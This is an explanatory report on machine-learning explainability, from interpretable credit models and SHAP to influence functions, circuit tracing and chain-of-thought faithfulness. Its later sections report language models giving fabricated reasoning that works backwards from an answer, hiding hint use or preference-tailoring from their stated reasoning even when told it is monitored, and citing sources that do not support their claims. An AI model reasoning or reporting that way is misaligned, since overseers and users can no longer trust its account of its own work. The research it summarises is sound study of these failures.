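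Ordinary accuracy tests would not have caught the asthma problem, because the test patients with asthma had also received intensive care. Deleting the asthma term might even lower the measured accuracy, and it might leave part of the problem in place, since related inputs such as wheezing can carry some of the same pattern. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) suggests instead adding the missing factor that goes along with asthma and retraining the model. Here, that factor would presumably be how intensively the hospital treated each patient. But nobody knows that when a patient arrives, so the hospital would have to assume the same level of care for everyone.

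Caruana and colleagues also built a model with more than 4,000 terms to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. No doctor could read that many terms, so the researchers listed the ones that contributed most to each patient's score. For one patient with a predicted risk of 93%, the top six terms were mostly about recent hospital stays. Together they added about 1.5 to the patient's log odds, which were nearly 5 above average. A doctor who read only those six terms would see less than a third of what raised the score, even though every term in the model can be inspected.

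### Whether interpretable models cost accuracy

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for interpretable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She argues that post hoc explanations "must be wrong", because an explanation that matched the model everywhere would be the model, and nobody would need the original. If an explanation is right 90% of the time, a user can't tell whether a given case is in the other 10%.

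Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a secret formula that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica approximated it with a simple model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only age and criminal history, which correlate with race, so a model could imitate its scores well while using different inputs. Rudin also notes that COMPAS requires more than 130 entries. If clerks get 1% of the entries wrong, about 73% of forms contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). A model with three rules, using only age and the number of past crimes, was about as accurate as COMPAS.

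*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) replies that researchers should improve and test post hoc explanations rather than abandon them. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) replies that the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" also has to be verified, and the 4,000-term model shows why.

Rudin's argument that explanations must be wrong applies only to explanations that imitate the whole model. A statement about one prediction, such as "the bank would have approved this loan if the applicant had two more years of credit history", can be exactly true even though it leaves out nearly everything about the model.

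Rudin also claims that interpretable models often lose no accuracy on structured data, meaning tables with meaningful columns. The pneumonia results support this. The GAM with pairwise terms had an AUC of 0.858, compared with 0.849 for boosted trees and 0.846 for random forests. On hospital readmissions, it tied with boosted trees at 0.783. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) describes the comparison of modern GAMs in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) as strong evidence against a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

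Recent opaque models are harder to match. *TabArena* (2025), a benchmark for tabular data, ranks models by Elo rating, the system used in chess. With full tuning, the EBM scored 1292, LightGBM (a popular boosted-tree program) scored 1532, and the best model, a neural network, scored 1569. The 240-point gap means LightGBM would beat the EBM on about 80% of datasets. Elo ratings measure how often a model wins but not by how much, so the EBM's loss of accuracy could be small, and a small loss may be worth accepting.

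The loss of accuracy also depends on the problem. GAMs do worse when the outcome depends on many inputs interacting at once, according to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), but they remain competitive on tabular data, especially small datasets. Billa and colleagues compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. EBMs were among the best at predicting quantities, but no method was consistently best at yes-or-no predictions, such as whether a borrower will default.

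The Dublin company can settle the question for its own model by training an EBM and an opaque model on the same 400,000 loans and comparing the cost of their mistakes at the bank's threshold. If the EBM's mistakes cost 1% more, that is probably worth accepting to be able to find a pattern like the asthma one. A GAM is hardly practical for recognising tumours in images, where the inputs are millions of pixels, so developers depend much more on post hoc methods there.

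### LIME

Suppose that the company did build an opaque model, and that it uses only two inputs, length of credit history and income.

LIME, which Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2016, approximates the model near one case with a simple formula:

1. Make many copies of the applicant's file and change the inputs slightly in each.
2. Run the model on every copy.
3. Give more weight to the copies that are most like the original.
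4. Fit a linear formula to the weighted scores, and report its coefficients as the explanation.

LIME might find that each extra month of credit history lowers the score by 0.006. That could describe the model well for histories of up to about two years. But for the applicant's true history of 132 months, the formula gives 0.60 − 132 × 0.006 = −0.19, which isn't a possible probability. The result also depends on how much the copies vary. If they differ too little, the formula describes only tiny changes, and if too much, a straight line may fit badly everywhere.

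### Shapley values

SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published in 2017, takes the difference between a person's score and the average score and divides it among the inputs. It does this using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members.

The method needs the model's output when it knows only some of the inputs. Most models can't run with a blank, so SHAP fills in the unknown inputs with values from other applicants and averages the resulting scores. Suppose this gives:

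- 0.10 with neither input known
- 0.40 with only the credit history known
- 0.15 with only the income known
- 0.60 with both known

There is 0.50 to explain, the difference between 0.60 and 0.10. The contribution of each input depends on which one the model learns first, so SHAP averages over both orders:

| Order | Added by history | Added by income |
|---|---|---|
| History first | 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30 | 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20 |
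| Income first | 0.60 − 0.15 = 0.45 | 0.15 − 0.10 = 0.05 |
| Average | 0.375 | 0.125 |

Credit history therefore contributed 0.375 and income 0.125, for a total of 0.50. On its own, credit history would add only 0.30 and income only 0.05. The remaining 0.15 arises because the model treats a short history and this income as worse together than separately, and the Shapley rule splits that amount equally between them. Someone who sees only the two final figures can't tell that the inputs interacted.

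For p inputs, the general formula for input j is

φⱼ = Σ [|S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p!] × [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)]

where S runs over every set of inputs that doesn't include j, |S| is the number of inputs in the set, and v(S) is the average score when the model knows only those inputs. The number of sets doubles with each input. Two inputs require four averages, but 30 require about a billion, so the software normally estimates the result from a sample or uses shortcuts for particular types of model.

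Filling in missing inputs can create absurd people, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years of credit history, and the model's scores for them affect the result. Another version of SHAP fills in only values that are plausible given the known inputs. But *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) notes that this version can give a large share to a completely irrelevant input.

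To find what the applicant would have scored with the correct history, the bank has to run the model again with 132 months. Subtracting history's share from the score (0.60 − 0.375 = 0.225) does not give the right figure, because the 0.375 comes from comparing the applicant's false history with other people's histories, not with the applicant's true one.

### Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT

Neural networks allow a faster approach because software can easily compute their gradients. A gradient shows how quickly the output changes as one input changes slightly. An explanation that simply reports the gradient for each input fails if the output has levelled off. Suppose the output rises from 0 to 1 as an input goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At an input of 2, the gradient is zero, even though the output is 1 entirely because of that input.

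Integrated gradients solves this by starting from a baseline, an input that stands for "nothing there", such as a black image. The software moves from the baseline x̄ to the actual input x in small steps, measures the gradient at each step, averages the gradients and multiplies by the distance:

IGⱼ = (xⱼ − x̄ⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂xⱼ dα

In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives the correct contribution of 1.

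DeepLIFT, which IBM's scheme lists under "traceability", also needs a baseline but doesn't take many steps. It runs the network on the baseline and on the actual input and records how much each neuron's activation differs. It then works backwards from the output, layer by layer, and divides each neuron's difference among the neurons that feed it. In the example, the input changed by 2 and the output by 1, so DeepLIFT assigns 0.5 to each unit of change in the input, and the input's contribution is again 1.

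For both methods, the choice of baseline can change the explanation. A black image represents "nothing there" poorly if the important part of an X-ray is dark. A baseline of zero income and zero credit history would be even worse for the loan model. The applicant's credit history would equal the baseline, so its contribution would be zero even though it was the main problem.

### Counterfactual explanations

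A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the inputs that would have changed the decision. Among altered files that get a different result, the software looks for the one, x′, that is closest to the real file x. With the bank's threshold, it minimises the distance d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≤ 0.50.

The Vienna applicant might be told: "Your file showed a credit history of 0 months. With 18 months and the same income, your score would have been 0.49, and the bank would have approved the loan." The applicant would notice the mistake immediately. "Credit history contributed 0.375" would be much less helpful, because it omits the value the bank had on file. The EU Court of Justice suggested the first kind of explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

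Anyone with access to the model can check a counterfactual explanation by making the change it describes to the input and running the model again. If the decision changes as described, the explanation is true of that model at that decision threshold. This makes counterfactuals the easiest post hoc explanations to verify, though each describes only one possible change.

There are usually many others. The bank could truthfully tell the same applicant that an extra €900 of monthly income would have been enough, and the applicant would never learn about the zero. Software can also suggest changes that nobody can make, such as becoming ten years younger, unless the developer rules them out. The statement also isn't a promise, because the bank may be using a different model in 18 months.

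### Testing explanations of images

For images, attribution methods produce saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered most to the prediction. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether such maps depend on the model at all. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and made new maps after each step. Randomising the weights erases what the network learned, so a faithful map should change a great deal.

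In another test, a network was trained to memorise shuffled labels for its training images. This network has not learned the real relationship between images and labels, so its saliency maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

Plain gradients and GradCAM, which highlights larger regions, passed both tests. Guided backpropagation and guided GradCAM produced almost the same maps however much of the network the researchers randomised. Their maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without a trained model. Such a map outlining a tumour would look convincing to a doctor even if the network's diagnosis were random.

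After the researchers randomised much of the network, integrated gradients still showed the outline of a bird, but the positive and negative contributions were scrambled. People judging by eye could easily have missed the change.

Later work complicated these findings. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the results depend on the task. In its experiments, networks learned to identify just one of two objects in specially built images, and guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed the test. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), DeepLIFT's maps did respond to randomised weights. Researchers still use the test, for instance in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025).

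If a method fails the test on a given task, that is good evidence that it won't help developers debug a model on that task. Passing is only weak evidence that the method is faithful, because a method that produced meaningless numbers from the weights would also pass.

### Methods that disagree

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One interviewee recalled a loan refusal in which one method showed a bankruptcy contributing to the refusal and another showed it weighing against the refusal.

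The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients, on four datasets. For a model that sorts news articles by topic, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of the top 11 words. On images, LIME and SHAP agreed closely when both scored large patches (a rank correlation of 0.90). Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of slightly noisy copies of an image, scored single pixels, and the correlation between them was 0.001.

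Some measures also overstate how much explanation methods agree. For COMPAS data with seven inputs, Krishna and colleagues compared the five inputs that each method ranked highest. Two random lists of five out of seven would overlap by 71% on average, so even a high overlap is weak evidence that the methods agree.

Some of the disagreement arises because the methods measure different things. Plain gradients agreed consistently with SmoothGrad, and integrated gradients agreed consistently with a method that multiplies each gradient by its input, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. Suppose a model computes 2a + b for a case where a = 1 and b = 10. The gradients are 2 and 1, so a small change in a affects the output more than the same change in b. The contributions compared with a baseline of zero are 2 and 10, so b contributes more to the output. Both results are correct,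 but a user who doesn't know which measure the software reports can easily draw the wrong conclusion.

When explanations conflict, users often have no good way to choose between them. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked how they would resolve the conflicts. In 86% of responses, participants relied on an arbitrary rule, such as preferring a favourite method, or didn't know what to do.

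*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that different explanation methods agree more often. This could reduce confusion, but two methods can agree and both be wrong. If they agree because the training made the model simpler, an interpretable model might be a better choice.

Even a single method can give different explanations when the provider retrains the model. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) describe a credit model that uses income and debt-to-income ratio, which are strongly correlated. Retraining on the same data with a different random seed can change which of the two inputs SHAP ranks first. They found this instability in 68% of 77 public datasets.

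Researchers have proved that no method can always rank inputs by importance faithfully and consistently without allowing ties. When two inputs such as income and debt ratio carry much the same information, training can produce two equally good models, one relying more on income and the other on the debt ratio. A faithful ranking would put income higher for the first model and the debt ratio higher for the second, so a ranking that stays the same must either be wrong about one model or leave the two inputs tied.

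Caraker and colleagues recommend training at least 25 models and averaging their SHAP values, which produces ties between inputs whose order is arbitrary. This makes sense for a provider's general documentation on which inputs matter. It is less suitable for explaining a refusal to an applicant, because the refusal came from one model, which the average may not describe.

### Attributions and "what if" questions

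People often read an attribution as advice, but Bilodeau and colleagues showed that even a perfectly computed attribution is not a reliable guide to what to change. If income counted against an applicant, more income would not necessarily help.

Their result covers methods with two properties. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the person's score and the baseline score, as SHAP's did for the applicant. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of one curve per input, each input's attribution depends only on its own curve. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

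An attribution that satisfies completeness can't show an applicant which way the score would move if an input changed, even when the model has only one input. Suppose that input is credit history, the applicant's score is 0.60 and the average is 0.10. Completeness requires the attributions to add up to the difference, so credit history gets 0.50. An extra month of history might slightly lower the score in one such model and slightly raise it in another, but the attribution is 0.50 in both.

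Bilodeau and colleagues proved that this happens with many inputs too, provided that the model is flexible enough, as neural networks usually are. For any two kinds of behaviour near a given case, there are models that behave in those two ways and have the same attribution. A test that tries to tell them apart from the attribution alone satisfies

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

where sensitivity is the chance of detecting a behaviour that is present and specificity is the chance of not reporting one that is absent. Flipping a coin does equally well.

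The theorem concerns the worst case, and attributions might work better on real models. To check, the researchers trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, including one about credit approval. They tested whether attributions could predict whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to an input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, probably because they measure only the effects of small changes to the inputs, but no method did well on images.

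The researchers' solution is to change the input and run the model again. Suppose that inputs and scores both run from 0 to 1, and that the score never changes faster than the input. A tester wants to know whether the score moves by at least 0.01 when one input rises by up to 0.05. By their formula, five runs at random values would detect such a change at least 92% of the time (1 − 0.6⁵). Checking ten inputs in combination takes about 20,000 runs, which is trivial for a credit model but could require a lot of computation for a very large one.

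SHAP's arithmetic is still correct despite the theorem. Under the Shapley rule, the applicant's history accounts for 0.375 of the difference from the average. An interpretable model has the same problem if the bank reports only one number per input. But an EBM's whole curve for an input is available, so anyone can see whether it rises or falls from the applicant's value.

### Choosing a method

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, argue that developers should start from the decision an explanation is meant to improve. They point out that an explanation contains no new information about the world, because software computes it from the inputs and the prediction. A perfect reasoner who already had both would gain nothing from it. Explanations can help only because real people fail to use all the information they have.

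Guo and colleagues illustrate this with a doctor who decides from chest X-rays and other data whether to order a biopsy. They compared how much LIME, SHAP and similar past cases would each reveal about the disease to someone who saw only the explanation. The similar cases were more informative than LIME or SHAP, but all three fell far short of the patient's full data. They also cite an analysis of 370 studies of AI-assisted decisions, in which adding an explanation did not significantly improve the decisions. A provider therefore shouldn't assume that a faithful explanation will help its users.

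For the questions that come up most often about a scoring model, these are reasonable choices:

| Question | Method | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Could a wrong entry have caused this refusal? | A counterfactual for each main input, showing the value on file | Run the altered file, and compare the value with the person's own records |
| What would the score be with the correct entry? | Run the model again | Use the same model version |
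| Why is this score above average? | The terms of an interpretable model, or SHAP | Repeat with a different comparison group |
| Does the model react to something it should ignore, such as a hospital's watermark on an X-ray? | Change or remove it and run the model again | Repeat on many images |
| Has the model learned a dangerous pattern that nobody has thought of? | An interpretable model | Ask an expert to read every important term |

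SHAP is the right method only for the question about an above-average score, but data scientists use it for nearly all the questions. Post hoc methods are weakest on the question about unknown patterns, because they explain only the cases that somebody chooses to examine. To discover the asthma pattern with such a method, the pneumonia researchers would have had to pick patients with asthma and find their low scores suspicious.

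Whoever provides an explanation should state the method, the baseline or comparison group, and the model version, so that someone else can reproduce the explanation. People can deliberately produce misleading explanations, so a regulator should generate its own from the model in use rather than rely on the company's.

The bank can test the Vienna applicant's refusal without attribution methods by entering 132 months, running version 3.1 again and checking whether the score falls below 0.50. If it falls to 0.08, the false zero caused the refusal. If it falls only to 0.55, the bank would have refused the loan anyway, and the applicant is entitled to ask about the other reasons.

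## Tracing a language model's output to its training data and internal workings

The Vienna bank's credit model turns a fixed list of inputs into one number, so a score for each input is a manageable explanation. Suppose the bank also runs a chatbot, which falsely tells a customer, in an answer 450 word fragments long, that they can repay their mortgage early without a fee. The bank wants to know where the claim came from.

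The chatbot's model made 450 separate predictions, each based on the question and everything it had already written. If the question is 50 fragments long, scoring every input to every prediction gives about 124,000 scores, more than 80% of which link one part of the answer to an earlier part. The scores, whether Shapley values or a saliency map, might show that "without a fee" depended on the words "mortgage" and "early", which the bank could have guessed. They can't show where the claim came from if it wasn't in the question.

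A claim in a chatbot's answer could have come from the training data, from a calculation that combined several things the model had learned, or from a document the chatbot looked up. Researchers have tried to trace outputs to all three. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and that text is the easiest explanation of the output to obtain.

### Influence functions

The direct way to find out whether a training document caused an output is to remove the document, retrain the model and check whether the output becomes less likely. Nobody can do this for billions of documents. Influence functions, which Koh and Liang adapted from statistics to neural networks in 2017, estimate the result without retraining. In the form used by Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, the influence of a training example z on an output z′ is

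I(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

L is the loss, which is low when the model gives a text a high probability. The gradient ∇L(z) lists how the loss on the training example z changes with each of the model's weights, which determines how training on z adjusts them. ∇L(z′) is the same list for the output z′. If the two gradients point in similar directions, training on z also made the output more likely.

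H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the average loss over all the training data curves as the weights change. Where the loss curves sharply, removing one example hardly moves a weight, because moving it far would raise the loss on the other examples. Suppose a model has two weights, and the output's gradient is (1, 1), example A's is (2, 0) and example B's is (0, 1). Multiplying the gradients alone gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1. If the curvature is 4 for the first weight and 0.5 for the second, dividing by it changes A's score to 2/4 = 0.5 and B's to 1/0.5 = 2, so B is more influential.

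For a model with a billion weights, the curvature matrix H has 10¹⁸ entries, far too many to compute with. Gradient similarity, the approximation that takes the least compute, leaves H out and would put A and B in the wrong order. TrackStar estimates the curvature from compressed gradients, and EK-FAC builds it layer by layer from much smaller matrices. Both must process the training data at least once before they can score anything.

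Even approximating influence functions takes a lot of computation. In *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025), an EK-FAC run took over an hour on a model with only about 1.6 million weights. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) was the first to apply influence functions to language models with at least 810 million weights. Because of the computation required, its researchers studied models smaller than the assistant whose answers they wanted to explain. They warned that influence patterns change a lot with model size, so their conclusions might not hold for the assistant.

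The formula also assumes that training has minimized the loss, but developers usually stop before that. It measures the influence of one document at a time. If 200 web pages state the same fact, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, so even a correct calculation would give each page an influence near zero, although the model learned the fact from them collectively.

### Testing influence functions against known sources

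Researchers can test these methods on cases where they already know the source. Sindlinger and colleagues created such cases by training small language models twice, once on a full collection of text and once without the sentences that contained a certain fact or grammatical pattern, such as the agreement between "boy" and "himself" in "The boy hurt himself". If only the first model prefers "himself" to "herself" there, it learned the pattern from the removed sentences, and a good method should rank those sentences near the top.

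On average, the top-ranked examples were relevant to the output, but they did not always contain the pattern or fact. The results varied with the pattern, the size of the model and the approximation used. Sindlinger and colleagues cite earlier work on models with 7 and 35 billion weights, in which documents supporting a fact were among the 500 highest-scoring in only 30–55% of cases.

In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) further trained a model on documents containing invented facts, such as that a made-up function always returns a certain value. The model could have learned these facts only from those documents. When a single document taught each fact, TRAK, another gradient-based method, found the right document about 90% of the time. When 50 documents taught each fact, TRAK found fewer than 10% of them, and the share EK-FAC found fell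 from 70% to 45%. Adding irrelevant documents worded like the test question reduced TRAK's share to nearly zero. An ordinary keyword search did well throughout because the invented names were distinctive.

Yu and colleagues traced part of the problem to the loss. If the model gives a word the probability p, the usual loss is −log p. Its gradient is related to that of another loss, the negative log-odds, as follows:

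∇(−log p) = (1 − p) × ∇(−log[p / (1 − p)])

By the end of training, the model may predict the key word in a document with 99% probability. The factor (1 − p) then shrinks that word's gradient to a hundredth of its size, while words the model still predicts badly keep most of theirs. The document's score therefore mostly reflects words unrelated to the fact.

Yu and colleagues switched to the log-odds loss and counted only the highest-scoring words in each document. This raised the share of correct documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points across several methods. In one test, the share rose from 1% to 100%. Part of the improvement carried over to an existing set of facts, where the new loss did up to 4.9 times better in a test that retrained the model. However, finding the right documents among a few thousand about invented functions is much easier than finding them on the internet.

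*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) notes that, in several studies of large language models, influence estimates only weakly matched what happened when developers removed or reweighted the data. If an influence function pointed the bank's supplier to a web page about another bank's mortgages, the supplier would have reason to suspect that page, but would still need to retrain the model without it and any similar pages to confirm the suspicion.

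### Finding matching text with OLMoTrace

The Allen Institute for AI publishes the full training data of its OLMo models, which makes a simpler search possible. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a tool that looks for the exact words of an answer in that data:

1. Starting from each word in the answer, it finds the longest passage that also appears in the training data, and drops passages that lie inside longer ones.
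2. It keeps the passages that are longest and made up of the rarest words. For an answer of 458 fragments, it keeps 23.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each passage.
4. It ranks the documents by how many distinctive words they share with the question and answer.

The first step is fast because the developers sorted every position in the training data alphabetically by the text that follows it. As with a dictionary, each comparison can halve the range left to search, so about 42 comparisons can find a phrase among 4.6 trillion fragments. The first three steps took 4.46 seconds on average. The tool ran on one server with 40 terabytes of fast storage and no graphics processors, so the search needs little computing power.

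In one example, an OLMo model wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair. OLMoTrace showed training documents with the same words, and a user could open the original web page and decide whether to trust it. But the top-ranked documents were often only moderately relevant, averaging 1.82 on a scale from 0 to 3 when another language model graded them.

A match does not show that the document caused the output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, uses a short biography of Celine Dion as an example and presents the process as a way to attribute memorised content. One matching passage is "Her career took off when she won the 1988". The survey's claim is too strong, because many pages probably describe Dion's career in similar words, and the model might have written the same sentence without the matched page. A match also does not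 show that the output is true, because the matched page can contain the same false statement. Liu and colleagues themselves warn against treating the documents as causes of the output or as evidence for it.

A document can also cause an output without matching it. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested whether OLMoTrace could find the source of computer code after the variables were renamed. On passages longer than 15 fragments, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 points lower at ranking the true source than a method that compares sets of small "fingerprints". OLMoTrace could likewise miss the page behind the mortgage claim if that page used different wording, such as "no early repayment charge".

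*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace to match the text of a model's moral judgements to its training data. Of the matching words, 86% were in the model's intermediate reasoning and about 1% were in its decision. Text matching therefore gave almost no information about the decision, which is the part of the output that people would most want to trace. This doesn't show that the model reached its decisions independently, because a decision is only a few words long.

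### Following the calculation inside the model

If the model combined several facts to reach its answer, no single document contains the answer, and researchers have to examine the model's calculation. Individual neurons are hard to interpret because most of them respond to several unrelated things. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a second set of units, called features, to reproduce the neurons' combined output. The training penalises activating many features at once, so only about a hundred are active for each word fragment. Many features respond to something people recognise, such as Texas, and researchers label them by reading the passages that activate them.

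Putting the features in place of the neurons produces a replacement model. For a small research model, the best replacement chose the same next fragment as the original on 50% of test prompts. To explain a particular output, the researchers add a correction wherever the replacement's calculation differs from the original's, so that both give exactly the same result on that prompt. They then draw an attribution graph, in which arrows connect the active features. The weight of an arrow from feature s to feature t is

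A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is how active s is and w(s→t) is the strength of its connection to t. The arrows into a feature add up to its total input. A graph for a short prompt can have millions of arrows, so software removes the least important parts. This typically cuts the number of nodes to a tenth and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They asked it to complete the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". The graph showed that features for Dallas activated features for Texas. These combined with features for "capital" to activate others that made the model more likely to write "Austin". The graph also showed a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model used a shortcut alongside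 the two-step route.

The graph describes the replacement model, and Claude could work differently, so the researchers changed the activity inside Claude itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, Claude named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features that prompt it to name a capital, it wrote something other than a capital. They then replaced the activity for Texas with the activity for California, taken from the same sentence about Oakland, and Claude answered "Sacramento". This is much better evidence than the graph alone, because the researchers predicted how the output would change and then changed it.

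The method gave the researchers satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even the successful graphs captured only a small part of what the model did. A trained analyst usually understood a graph within one or two hours. If failures take as long as successes, each explained output requires four to eight hours of skilled work. The features must also be trained first. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that this would take 210 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip, for a model with 2 billion weights and 3,844 hours for one with 9 billion.

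Some failures occur because the graph takes the model's attention pattern as given and doesn't explain it. Attention is the part of a language model that moves information between positions in the text. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude three options for the year the Second World War ended, and it correctly chose B, 1945. The graph showed that Claude wrote "B" because that letter belonged to the correct option, but not how Claude had identified the correct option. An explanation of the mortgage claim could easily leave out the important step in the same way.

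Outsiders can use the method too. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library for popular models with downloadable weights. *ADAG* (2026) automated much of the analyst's work with software that groups related parts of the graph and describes each group in words. Its experiments used the model's own neurons, so no features had to be trained. But ADAG also holds attention fixed when it computes the graph, so it probably fails on questions like the one about the war, because faster labelling doesn't help if the graph is missing the important steps.

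### The model's own stated reasoning

Reading a model's written reasoning takes minutes and requires no special tools. But the model generates this text the same way it generates any other, and nothing guarantees that it reflects the calculation behind the answer. Lindsey and colleagues found a case where Claude wrote what looked like an ordinary calculation, but had actually started from the answer it was meant to reach and worked backwards, making up an intermediate result that would lead there.

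Most tests of faithfulness plant a hint and check whether the reasoning mentions it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes the best-known one, which Chen and colleagues ran in 2025. They gave two models multiple-choice questions with six kinds of hint, such as an expert's supposed opinion or a leaked answer key. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. Unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so detailed reasoning isn't good evidence that it is faithful. When training had rewarded models for exploiting hints, their reasoning mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

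Young repeated the test on 12 models with downloadable weights. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of six hints pointing to a wrong answer. The hint changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the models acknowledged it in their reasoning in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models did not consistently have higher rates. Models acknowledged the hint in 79.4% of cases when it was a stolen answer key, but in only 35.5% when it was a claim that they had given the same answer before.

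Young found a faithfulness rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, almost twice the 39% that Chen and colleagues found for the same model. This does not show that reasoning became more faithful between the two studies, because Young used more explicit hints and a more lenient judge, and the model may have changed in the meantime. Classifying Young's cases a second way raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%. These percentages are useful for comparing models within one study, but none of them is the general rate at which a model's reasoning can be trusted.

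Young also searched the reasoning and the final answers for words related to the hint. They appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. A keyword search doesn't distinguish a passing mention from an admission, but a gap this large means a customer who sees only the chatbot's answer gets much less information than an investigator who can read the reasoning.

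In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested a situation closer to an agent's work. They gave 15 models information about a user's opinions, either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, such as an email search. Some of this information stated the preference outright, and some required the model to infer it from raw emails. Among the answers that matched the user's preference, they measured how often the model's reasoning stated a decision to tailor the answer.

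In all 15 models, this decision appeared in the reasoning less often when the information came from a tool or when the model had to infer the preference. The gap between user messages and tools ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close the gap. Some answers may have matched the preference by coincidence, which would lower the rates even if the reasoning was faithful. But the wording was identical in messages and tools, so a company whose agents read emails and databases shouldn't rely on tests that put every hint in the user's message.

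The problem also occurs without planted hints, which are artificial. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for models that gave the same answer to contradictory questions, such as yes to both "Is A larger than B?" and "Is B larger than A?", with a different argument each time. Models trained to reason at length did better, but their stated reasoning was still not entirely faithful.

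Some researchers reply that reasoning doesn't have to be complete to be useful. If it reveals a bad motive even half the time, a monitor who reads thousands of transcripts will catch many cases. That is a good argument for monitoring, but it doesn't help the bank with a single answer. If the chatbot's reasoning includes "the customer's contract allows free early repayment", the bank can check that claim, but it can't conclude from reasoning that mentions no source that there was none. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) proposes checking stated reasoning against attribution graphs, though the check can only be as good as the graphs.

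### Cited sources

Chatbots that search the web usually attach links to their sentences. A reader can open a link and check whether the page supports the claim, which is often more useful than knowing which training document influenced the model.

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models that wrote research reports with citations. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, over 94% of the links worked and over 80% led to a page on the right topic. But the share of cases in which the page supported the claim ranged from only 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. A reader who clicked on a few links and saw relevant pages could easily trust the report too much.

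More searching made the citations worse. As the limit on tool uses rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Onweller and colleagues suggest that the models mix up facts when they combine too many pages. The scoring was also strict. It applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, so some failures may be sentences that the citation wasn't meant to support. Stronger models released since then may do better.

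*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examined three open-source research systems, each made up of several agents that pass notes to one another. Citation recall, the share of claims needing a citation that were supported by the sources they cited, was 58.7% for Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit, which runs on a much smaller model. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) likewise found that about 42% of a small model's cited claims lacked support even in its best configuration.

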